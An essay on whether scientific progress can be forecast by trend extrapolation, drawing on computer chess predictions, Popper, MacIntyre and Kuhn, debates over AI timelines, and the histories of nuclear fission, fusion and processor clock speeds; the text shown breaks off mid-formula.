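# Can scientific progress be extrapolated?

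## What does it mean to extrapolate scientific progress?

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming it will keep changing as it has so far. A forecaster plots past values, fits a line or curve through them and extends it to estimate the value in a future year, or the year in which the quantity will reach a given value. The method requires no understanding of what causes the change, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, class it among "non-causal models". They give Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip, as a highly successful example.

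It is easy to extend a chart of steady improvement to predict the date of some future achievement. Sceptics object that research does not progress steadily, because researchers get stuck, abandon approaches and make discoveries in an order that nobody foresaw. In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser retells a story about the mathematician David Hilbert. In the early 1920s Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He said that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that none would see a proof that a certain number built from the square root of two is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the last result within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994,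 and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

The chart and the story about Hilbert concern different things, and much of the dispute turns on what exactly the forecaster is extending.

### Inputs, performance and arrival

Some forecasts extend trends in the inputs to a field, such as money, researchers and computing power. Others extend trends in a measure of performance, such as the top speed of aircraft. A third kind predicts when a discovery or capability will arrive, such as a proof, a vaccine or a machine that beats the world chess champion. Because the event has not happened yet, it has no trend of its own to extend. People usually extend an input or a performance measure instead and convert the result into a date, but that conversion can be wrong even if the trend continues.

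Computer chess has unusually good records of all three. Its performance measure is the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings determines the share of points that each should score against the other. In the common version, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and 200 points gives 76%.

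Phelps and Whitley (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion among chess programmers and players, contains an example of the conversion. One contributor suggested that a good program on a 100 MHz Pentium processor might beat the champion. Another, Richard Title, estimated how much the faster chip would raise a program's rating. It would run about four times as fast as the 50 MHz chip before it, which was not enough to search even one extra ply (one move by one side). Each ply was worth about 200 rating points, so a program rated 2400 would reach 2600 at best, well short of the champion.

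The figure of 200 points per ply was itself an extrapolation. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* traces its history. Ken Thompson had his program Belle play copies of itself that searched to different depths, and found a steady gain of about 200 points per ply. A follow-up experiment with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. By 1990, two groups that had worked at Carnegie Mellon University held opposite views of what deeper search would achieve. Hans Berliner's group concluded that depth without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Feng-hsiung Hsu's group projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies would reach a rating of 3400, far above any human. Hsu's machine evolved into IBM's Deep Blue, whose strength, in Regan's judgement, fell between the two projections.

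Everyone in that argument accepted that computers would get faster, but they disagreed about how much the speed would improve computers' chess. A 2018 blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that computing capacity and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially for over thirty years while chess ratings rose roughly linearly. The rating a computer can reach with a given amount of computing power also depends on its software. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish 8, a chess program of the 2010s, would play at Garry Kasparov's rating of 2850 on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. That processor was on sale three years before Deep Blue's victory, but the software did not exist yet.

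### Roadblocks, dead ends and S-curves

A few terms help describe how progress departs from a trend line. A *line of inquiry* is a body of research that pursues one approach to a problem. A *roadblock* is an obstacle that stops or slows the work and that someone may later remove or bypass. A *dead end* is a line of inquiry that cannot reach its goal. While work is stalled, researchers may not be able to tell which of the two they face, and they often recognise a dead end only in hindsight. A roadblock postpones the forecast date, whereas a dead end leaves the forecast without any basis unless another line of inquiry takes over.

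Progress can also slow because a field is approaching a limit. An *S-curve* describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Telephone ownership in a town might grow this way. A few households buy a telephone, then most of their neighbours do, and eventually few households are left without one. The *inflection point* is where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. Well before that point, an S-curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, so you couldn't tell from early ownership figures alone how many households the town has.

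Chess ratings may have a ceiling of this sort. Regan argues that a very strong program could draw some fraction of its games against any opponent. If it drew one game in ten and lost the rest, it would score 5% of the points, and under the Elo formula no opponent could earn a rating more than about 510 points above it by playing it. Regan finds that gains flatten over 37 years of computer chess events, although his measure, which compares each move with the choices of another program, loses precision above 3000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which uses a Swedish list of ratings from games between programs, treats the rise from 1984 to 2018 as linear. Whether progress appears to have slowed therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

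### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from sustained work and money, from "insight", which is progress that needs a new and unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video game publishers often announce over-optimistic release dates, but the dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law may be the extreme case, since the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to a predictable curve.

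Insights are harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will settle the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what they want to prove. If human-level AI (AI that can do roughly what people can do across intellectual work) depends on a missing idea, forecasters do not even have a statement of the problem that idea would solve. Armstrong and Sotala allow that several different insights might each be enough on its own, which would make it less uncertain when the first of them would arrive, but they add that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

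Armstrong and Sotala accept a forecast based on effort only if its author first shows that effort is all the goal requires. They find that this step is often missing from arguments that AI will arrive once computers match the brain in operations per second. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge made a forecast of this kind based on hardware trends. As Muehlhauser notes, Vinge conceded in a 2003 reprint that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved.

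Many fields progress through both insight and grind. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) attributes forty years of gains in computer chess "especially" to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. He also credits stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and a handful of good ideas that programmers picked out by trial and error. If he is right, computer chess needed some insight and an enormous amount of grind, which may be why its trend held so well.

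### The computer chess forecast

Moravec's chart shows chess programs rising from an Elo rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year. World champions were rated on the same scale, at around 2700 to 2800, and by the definition of Elo, a program with the champion's rating would be expected to score half the points against him. A forecaster who set the target rating 100 points too high or too low would have shifted the predicted date by only about two years.

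According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, David Levy, a Scottish International Master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. In 1986 he extended the ratings that chess programs had achieved between 1967 and 1985, and his graph reached world champion level in 1994. But at a 1984 conference, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the museum's *Endgame*.

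At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Levy asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would defeat the human champion. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Muehlhauser reports the answers as follows:

| Year given in 1989 | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 13 |
| 1997 | 1 |
| 1998–2009 | 17 |
| 2010–2056 | 11 |
| Never | 1 |

Muehlhauser takes this as a success for simple extrapolation, since most of the participants were too pessimistic, while people who merely extended the trend, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990, came almost exactly to 1997. The comparison is a little generous to the trend line, because Levy's own extension was three years too early. Jay Whitley, who summarised the survey for the 1993 discussion, put its mean at 2005 and its median at about 2000, which was three years too late and so as accurate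 as Levy's line. The line did far better than the people who said 2010 or later, including Levy himself, who answered 2014, twenty years after the date on his own graph.

Many of those who doubted the trend had specific reasons. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey, but by 1993 he had revised this to between 2010 and 2020. His program could not determine whether an isolated passed pawn (one with no friendly pawn beside it and no enemy pawn able to stop it) was an asset or a liability, because the answer lay too many moves ahead to find by search. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) documents a 1991 conference panel at which Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta expected existing methods to fall short of the champion "for a long time to come". He thought it would still be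 easy to set up positions that a machine a thousand times faster could not handle. Kasparov was asked in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000 and replied "No way" (Scientific American, 1990), but the machine Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that same year.

Hyatt and Schaeffer had found real weaknesses in the programs, but they wrongly assumed that programs would have to overcome them before beating the champion. Faster search could win games despite those weaknesses. A specialist's list of unsolved problems is poor evidence that a goal will take longer to reach, unless reaching it depends on solving those problems.

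Even this forecast was ambiguous, because Levy's question did not specify a single game or a whole match. One reader in 1993 answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. A short match is also a noisy test of strength. After the result, Levy (1997) concluded only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four players.

### The unknown threshold

Muehlhauser used the chess case to draw two conditions for forecasting AI by extrapolation. Progress on the chosen measure must be predictable enough to extend, and a known level of the measure must reliably imply the event of interest. Chess ratings met both conditions, but Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet found a measure that did so for human-level AI. One proposal was to measure the proportion of human abilities that software could already match and how fast that proportion was growing, but he saw no clear way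 to divide up human abilities or decide how much each one matters.

Finding a smoother measure would satisfy only the condition of predictability. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that nobody knows which height on the line matters. Their example is perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. A forecaster can extend the perplexity curve but cannot say in advance how well a model with a given score will play chess, so developers have to build the model to find out. They argue that the same holds for the level at which an AI could kill everyone.

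This is a strong objection to precise dates, but some uses of extrapolation remain. Predicting next year's score on a test requires no threshold. Partial knowledge of the threshold would also help. If it lies between a lower and an upper level, and the measure climbs at a constant rate, the range of possible dates is the gap between the levels divided by the yearly gain. In chess, an uncertainty of 200 points came to roughly four years. For human-level AI, the researchers who disagree have no agreed lower and upper levels to use in this calculation.

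The resulting disagreements can be large. In a 2009 conversation that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky thought it fairly obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within 10 to 100 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allowed machines far smarter than people, but thought "a few thousand years" was more reasonable. Muehlhauser himself thought in 2013 that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away.

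## Why might discoveries be impossible to predict?

Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagreed by thousands of years, and Muehlhauser hoped that a better measure would narrow such gaps. Some philosophers have argued that no measure could do this, because nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge even in principle. If they are right, the chess forecast worked only because programmers already had the main idea of searching ahead through possible moves.

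### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and so to foretell the next stage of history. Marxism was the main example. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

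1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can support predictions, and historicism fails.

Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second, which Popper thought almost self-evident. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As naimisha_forest explains it, anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of the internet and how it would work would have made that idea part of the knowledge of 1957.

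Popper admitted that this was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor can learn the result of a calculation only by carrying it out, and by then the result is no longer in the future. Popper applied the same reasoning to a whole society of predictors that share their results.

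Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects to the short version of Popper's argument. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now, so it follows trivially that nobody knows any of it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition does not establish how much new knowledge there will be or whether someone can already guess what later scientists will accept. The article still considers it a good bet that unforeseen discoveries will shape history, but it bases this on the historical record rather than logic.

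The same article mentions another reply but sets it aside, although it matters more for forecasting. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Being able to describe what it would do was enough. The second premise therefore applies to predicting how an invention will work, but not to predicting that it will appear. Similarly, the people who answered Levy's survey in 1989 could name a year without knowing Deep Blue's design.

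Popper said that his argument ruled out historical predictions only so far as the growth of knowledge may affect what they predict. It left room for other social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. New knowledge often has a large effect on technology, so the argument still applies to many predictions about it. But Popper's claim was narrower than Samuel Brittan suggested in a 2005 review, which Routledge reprints among its praise for Popper's book. Brittan wrote that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

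Popper also argues in the book that trends, unlike laws of nature, hold only while the conditions behind them last. A trend that has run for centuries, such as population growth, can therefore change within a decade. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range technology forecasts, recounts how the historian Henry Adams ignored this distinction. In 1904 Adams turned the doubling rate of coal extraction into a general "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

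A forecaster can answer Popper's objection by stating the conditions the forecast depends on, for example by predicting the density of computer chips on the assumption that chipmakers keep raising their spending. This is close to the conditional kind of forecast that Popper accepted. It can still fail, but the forecaster has said what would make it fail.

### MacIntyre and the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a lecture in 1972 on unpredictability in human affairs, which covered topics from the Battle of Gettysburg to Gödel's theorem, according to SysCoI's *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021), a blog post about a recording of it. In *After Virtue* (1981), he developed Popper's point with a story set in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When another asks what a wheel is, the first describes a rim, a hub and an axle, and then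 realises that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the future.

MacIntyre's reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. To predict an invention, a forecaster must say what it is.
2. If the invention consists in a radically new concept, saying what it is means working out the concept.
3. Working out the concept amounts to making the invention.
4. So nobody can predict such an invention before somebody has made it.

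The television case counts against the first step. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted "something that lets two people move a load that now takes ten" without mentioning a rim or an axle. Medical researchers similarly forecast vaccines by naming the disease without specifying what the vaccine will contain.

The third step holds, or nearly holds, for the wheel, but people had the concept of a flying machine for centuries before anyone flew one. Sometimes a forecaster can describe an undiscovered thing in detail. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the properties of an element similar to aluminium, and a French chemist found the element, gallium, four years later. Mendeleev already had the concept of a chemical element and needed only a new instance of it.

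MacIntyre's argument is strongest where nobody can describe the discovery even by its function, as with nuclear fission, which most of the physicists bombarding uranium did not expect. It also limits forecasts of goals that are easy to describe, such as human-level AI. An engineer can estimate how long a bridge will take by listing the tasks and adding up the time for each. If some of the tasks on the way to human-level AI need concepts that nobody has yet, forecasters cannot list those tasks and have to estimate the total in some other way, for example from how long comparable goals have taken.

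MacIntyre himself thought that much of social life was predictable. One of the statistical regularities he said people can rely on is that a well-defined problem tends to be solved sooner when more qualified scientists work on it. This is very close to what Armstrong and Sotala call grind.

### Kuhn and the measurement of progress

Popper and MacIntyre asked whether anyone can foresee a discovery. The work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn raises a different question, whether anyone can measure progress before and after a large discovery on the same scale. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for the achievements that a scientific community treats as models for further work, together with the concepts and standards that go with them. Most of the time, scientists do what he called normal science, solving puzzles that arise within the paradigm.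 If enough results accumulate that don't fit the paradigm, the field may enter a crisis, and the community may adopt a rival paradigm, as physicists did when they replaced Newton's physics with Einstein's.

The difficulty for measurement is this:

1. Scientists judge progress by how many of their field's problems they have solved, and how well.
2. The paradigm determines which problems matter and what counts as a solution.
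3. A revolution changes both.
4. So a tally from before the revolution and a tally from after it do not lie on the same scale.

One of Kuhn's examples comes from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. They said that metals resemble one another more than their ores do because all metals contain phlogiston and the ores lack it. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory explained why metals gain weight when they burn, which the older theory handled badly, but it did not explain why metals are alike. How many solved problems chemistry gained from the change depends on whether the likeness of metals still counts as a problem. Kuhn called this situation *incommensurability*, a mathematical term for the lack of a common measure.

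In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn wrote that later scientific theories are generally better at solving puzzles than earlier ones, and that accuracy of prediction is one way to tell which theory is later. But he doubted that successive theories come closer to a final truth about what nature is made of.

Comparing how accurately theories predict is another way around the difficulty. Followers of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and followers of Copernicus, who put the Sun there, disagreed about almost everything in astronomy, but both could check where Mars appeared in the sky. Trend forecasters mostly use measures of this kind, such as an aircraft's top speed or a chess program's rating, which mean the same thing whatever theory lies behind the machine.

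A performance measure can miss a scientific revolution, though. Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died in 1543. Someone tracking only the errors in planetary tables would have seen little sign of the system's importance for two generations. Forecasters can use the same measure before and after a paradigm change, but they should not expect it to give much warning of the change.

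### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied several of these ideas to AI in a reply to Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted a *singularity* in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But he argues, in Fisher and Severini's summary, that each technology builds on the last and produces a steeper curve, so overall growth is exponential. He named this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

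Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, replied that science does not behave like this. Breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule, and new paradigms sometimes make scientists reconsider what they thought they had settled. They added that understanding a natural system gets harder as it deepens, because each further step calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They named this the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks the case into premises, which in shortened form are:

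1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. All three routes require an understanding that researchers do not have.
4. That understanding grows irregularly, and the complexity brake slows it.
5. So human-level AI will probably not arrive by 2045.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh treats the brake in the fourth premise as a case of diminishing returns. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he imagines an AI system that improves itself without end, with each gain half the size of the one before. If it starts at a level of 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, it never gets beyond 2. But shrinking gains do not always imply a limit. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink at every step, yet their sum eventually passes any level,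 though it grows more and more slowly.

More effort can also offset the brake. If each advance takes twice as much work as the one before it, but the number of researchers doubles between advances, the advances come at a steady pace. To conclude "not by 2045" from growing difficulty, Allen and Greaves would have needed figures for how fast the difficulty grows, how fast the effort grows and how far there is to go. AI Impacts similarly objects that the argument is qualitative and cannot show that slow progress will miss a particular date.

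As an example of rapid progress in software, Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about one minute. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 in this improvement and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. This example shows no slowdown, but Muehlhauser also says that examples of very slow progress are easy to find. In 2013 he named natural language processing as a part of AI where new advances clearly took far more effort than earlier ones. Within ten years, large language models had transformed it. Progress can slow within one line of inquiry and speed up again when another takes over, which is the kind of succession that Kurzweil's cascade relies on.

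Cannon (2011) objected early to the third premise in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer for brains, since a scan does not show how the scanned parts behave. The premise looks weaker for AI built from scratch. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s on large amounts of text, without a deep scientific theory of cognition. Those models' abilities therefore did not require such a theory, though human-level AI still might.

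In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen's "complexity brake" by arguing that the brain is less complicated than it looks. He reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, but we can infer little from it about how long the design will take to understand. Fermat's last theorem, for example, can be stated in one line but took more than 350 years to prove.

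Allen and Greaves also objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the behaviour of a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the gas's pressure and temperature follow precise laws. He argued that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while overall measures of computing follow a smooth path.

### When the total depends on one discovery

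The gas comparison is a good general reply to arguments from unpredictability. Suppose discoveries in a field occur independently, at an average of 100 per decade. For random events of this kind, the typical deviation from the average is the square root of the average, so a decade's total will usually be within about 10 of 100. We can predict this without knowing what any of the discoveries will be. The costs of many technologies have fallen fairly regularly, perhaps for a similar reason.

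With an average of four discoveries per decade, the typical deviation is two, or half the average. If the goal depends on one particular discovery, there is nothing to average. Discoveries also depend on one another in a way that gas molecules do not, since one missing idea can hold up much other work.

Hilbert's guess about when three mathematical problems would be solved shows how unreliable expert judgment can be when a forecast can't rely on averages. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not apply to it directly, because Hilbert could state exactly what he expected mathematicians to prove. He was one of the leading mathematicians of his time, yet he got the order backwards. The proof he thought nobody in his audience would live to see came in 1930, thirteen years before he died.

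Part of the explanation is that a well-known problem can require ideas that nobody has had yet. Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem relied on a link between two areas of mathematics that was first conjectured in the 1950s, so Hilbert could not have judged in the 1920s how much work the proof would take. MacIntyre's missing concepts can therefore make the date of a discovery uncertain even when the goal is clear.

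The story is only weak evidence about how badly experts forecast in general. Three problems can be solved in six orders, so a person guessing at random would get the order backwards one time in six. Muehlhauser's source, a 1980 book by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham, introduces Hilbert's words with "something like this", and people probably repeat the story because the reversal is so neat. Hilbert's list of 23 problems from 1900 is a larger sample that also suggests experts forecast badly. Mathematicians solved some quickly and others only after several decades, and many remain unsolved.

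Some forecasters have claimed certainty about an outcome while accepting that they cannot foresee the method. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the technical process that would lead to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and that this was "not important". He was right that one can forecast the singularity without knowing how it will come about, but his certainty needed further support. Fisher and Severini contrast him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 said a similar outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Bostrom thought both conditions likely but said that neither could be guaranteed in advance.

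The arguments from principle show that nobody can describe a discovery before its central idea exists, or list every step toward a goal that depends on such ideas. They still allow estimates of how fast performance on a given measure will improve, how often researchers in a field solve the problems they set themselves, or when somebody will reach a goal defined by what the result must do. The accuracy of earlier estimates indicates how accurate new ones are likely to be.

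## What happened when promising research was blocked?

Anyone who extends a trend has to assume something about the obstacles ahead. The five cases below, from the histories of physics, computing and medicine, show some of the ways research gets past an obstacle or fails to. They differ in how much a forecaster could have known beforehand.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association that anyone who hoped to draw useful power from atoms was talking "moonshine". He limited the claim to the means and knowledge of the day, and he had a sound reason for it. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and a proton must travel very fast to enter a nucleus. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*,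 Rutherford judged that accelerating the protons would take substantially more energy than splitting the nuclei released.

According to Wattenberg's *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took this as a personal challenge. By his own account, Szilard was crossing a London street that autumn when he thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

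Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. His 1934 patent application proposed beryllium, in a reaction that absorbs more energy than it releases. The application also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Like the people who predicted television, he could describe what the invention would do but not how it would work.

That same year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons, hoping to make element 93, one step beyond the heaviest element then known. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, recounts how they split uranium without noticing. Fermi expected one or two radioactive products and found more than four. He showed that one of them matched no element from 86 to 92 (uranium) and concluded that it was heavier than uranium. He did not test for much lighter elements, because physicists were sure that a neutron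 could not knock anything bigger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus.

This belief had theoretical support. In George Gamow's 1928 theory, two fragments of a nucleus must cross an electrical barrier to separate, and the chance of crossing it falls steeply as the fragments become more equal. The theory implied that uranium struck by a slow neutron was 10^453 times less likely to split into equal halves than to lose an alpha particle. But the calculation assumed that the neutron disturbs only one small cluster within the nucleus. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed that the neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. If the nucleus also behaves like a drop of liquid, that energy can make it wobble until it divides.

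Several people came close to discovering nuclear fission. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out that the uranium nucleus was breaking into large pieces. Fermi's group ran an experiment that could have revealed the fragments, but the aluminium foil they had wrapped around the uranium to block its natural alpha particles also stopped the fragments. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann reported signs of barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, and the physicist Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. Strassmann and Otto Hahn proved in December 1938 that the barium was there. Within a month Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had explained the split, and Frisch had detected the energy it released.

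A careful forecaster in 1936 could have known that the energy for fission was available. Pearson notes that a formula for nuclear masses from 1935 and 1936 implied that splitting a uranium nucleus would release about 200 million electronvolts, and that the fragments would have excess neutrons. But to predict fission, the forecaster would have had to distrust a theory that explained alpha decay very well, so giving fission a low probability would have been reasonable at the time.

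If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* recounts that even after the discovery of fission, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10 percent. He started the first self-sustaining reactor himself in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. Szilard had the right idea far earlier than anyone else. But when he wrote to warn the US government in 1939, he could not have said that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years, as If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out.

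### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Unlike Szilard, fusion researchers have long had a measure of how close they are. In 1955 John Lawson worked out that a useful fusion system needs fuel that is hot enough, and that the fuel's density multiplied by the time it stays confined must also be high enough. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, collect the results of decades of experiments on this basis. Researchers often combine the three quantities in the triple product:

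triple product = *n* × *T* × *τ*

Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees, and *τ* is how long the fuel holds its heat, in seconds.

Most of the early gains came from tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers that hold the fuel in magnetic fields. The figures below are from Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

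| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| JET | 1991 | 6.1 × 10^20 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| JET | 2021 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10^21 |

Between 1969 and 1995, the fusion triple product rose about 40,000-fold. It doubled every 1.7 years on average, slightly faster than the two years usually given for Moore's law. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 figure.

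The gains had come from a succession of new and mostly larger machines. After TFTR and JET, the next big step was ITER, an international project in France that has taken decades to plan and build. JET ran until 2023, but Wurzel and Hsu note that its last fuel campaigns were meant to produce long pulses and prepare for ITER, not to set a record. The stall is therefore weak evidence that tokamaks had reached a physical limit. A forecaster in 1995 could have predicted it by checking which machine was likely to set the next record and when it was due to start operating.

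The first experiment to release more fusion energy than went into the fuel used another method. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 laser beams heat a small container, whose X-rays crush a capsule of fuel. Since 2009 the project has aimed for a target gain (fusion energy released divided by laser energy delivered) above one, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). NIF's first campaign ended in 2012 without reaching it, and for years its best shots had a gain of about 0.03. In August 2021 one shot released 1.3 megajoules, eight times as much as experiments that spring and 25 times the 2018 record, according to Laser Focus World's *LLNL’s National Ignition Facility achieves 1.3 MJ fusion ignition* (2021). In December 2022 the gain reached 1.5.

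The triple product did not show this jump. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, a shot in June 2017 and the one in August 2021 have the same triple product, 1.6 × 10^22, but the gain was 0.03 in the first and 0.69 in the second. The later shot was more than twice as hot, and Wurzel and Hsu stress that extra density or confinement time cannot make up for low temperature. Once the fuel starts heating itself, it also flies apart sooner, which lowers the triple product even as the energy output rises. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the measure for NIF after August 2021. Physicists expected from theory that there would be a sudden rise once self-heating took over, but they could not predict when a shot would reach that point.

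In April 2025 NIF produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13. The Russian news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) describes a capsule redesign that reached that output. Engineers had varied the concentration of tungsten gradually across the capsule's shell instead of confining it to a layer with sharp edges, so that less of the shell mixed with the fuel. In two experiments the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the nearest comparable shot. At a meeting in March 2026, the laboratory still gave 8.6 megajoules as its record (LLNL, 2026).

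Power stations need a much higher gain. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical energy would probably take about 20 with magnetic confinement and about 100 with lasers. NIF's gain doesn't count the electricity that runs the lasers, which far exceeds the fusion output, and a laser power station would have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*.

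As of August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). Shankland wrote it for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own tokamak, SPARC, to be the next. The company says SPARC is nearly complete and will start up in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026).

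### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1979 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a rise of more than 750 times in 25 years. That is a doubling about every 2.6 years. In 2004 Intel canceled its planned 4 gigahertz Pentium 4.

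Heat was the reason, and a little algebra shows why it became a problem when it did. A transistor that switches *f* times a second uses power of roughly

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

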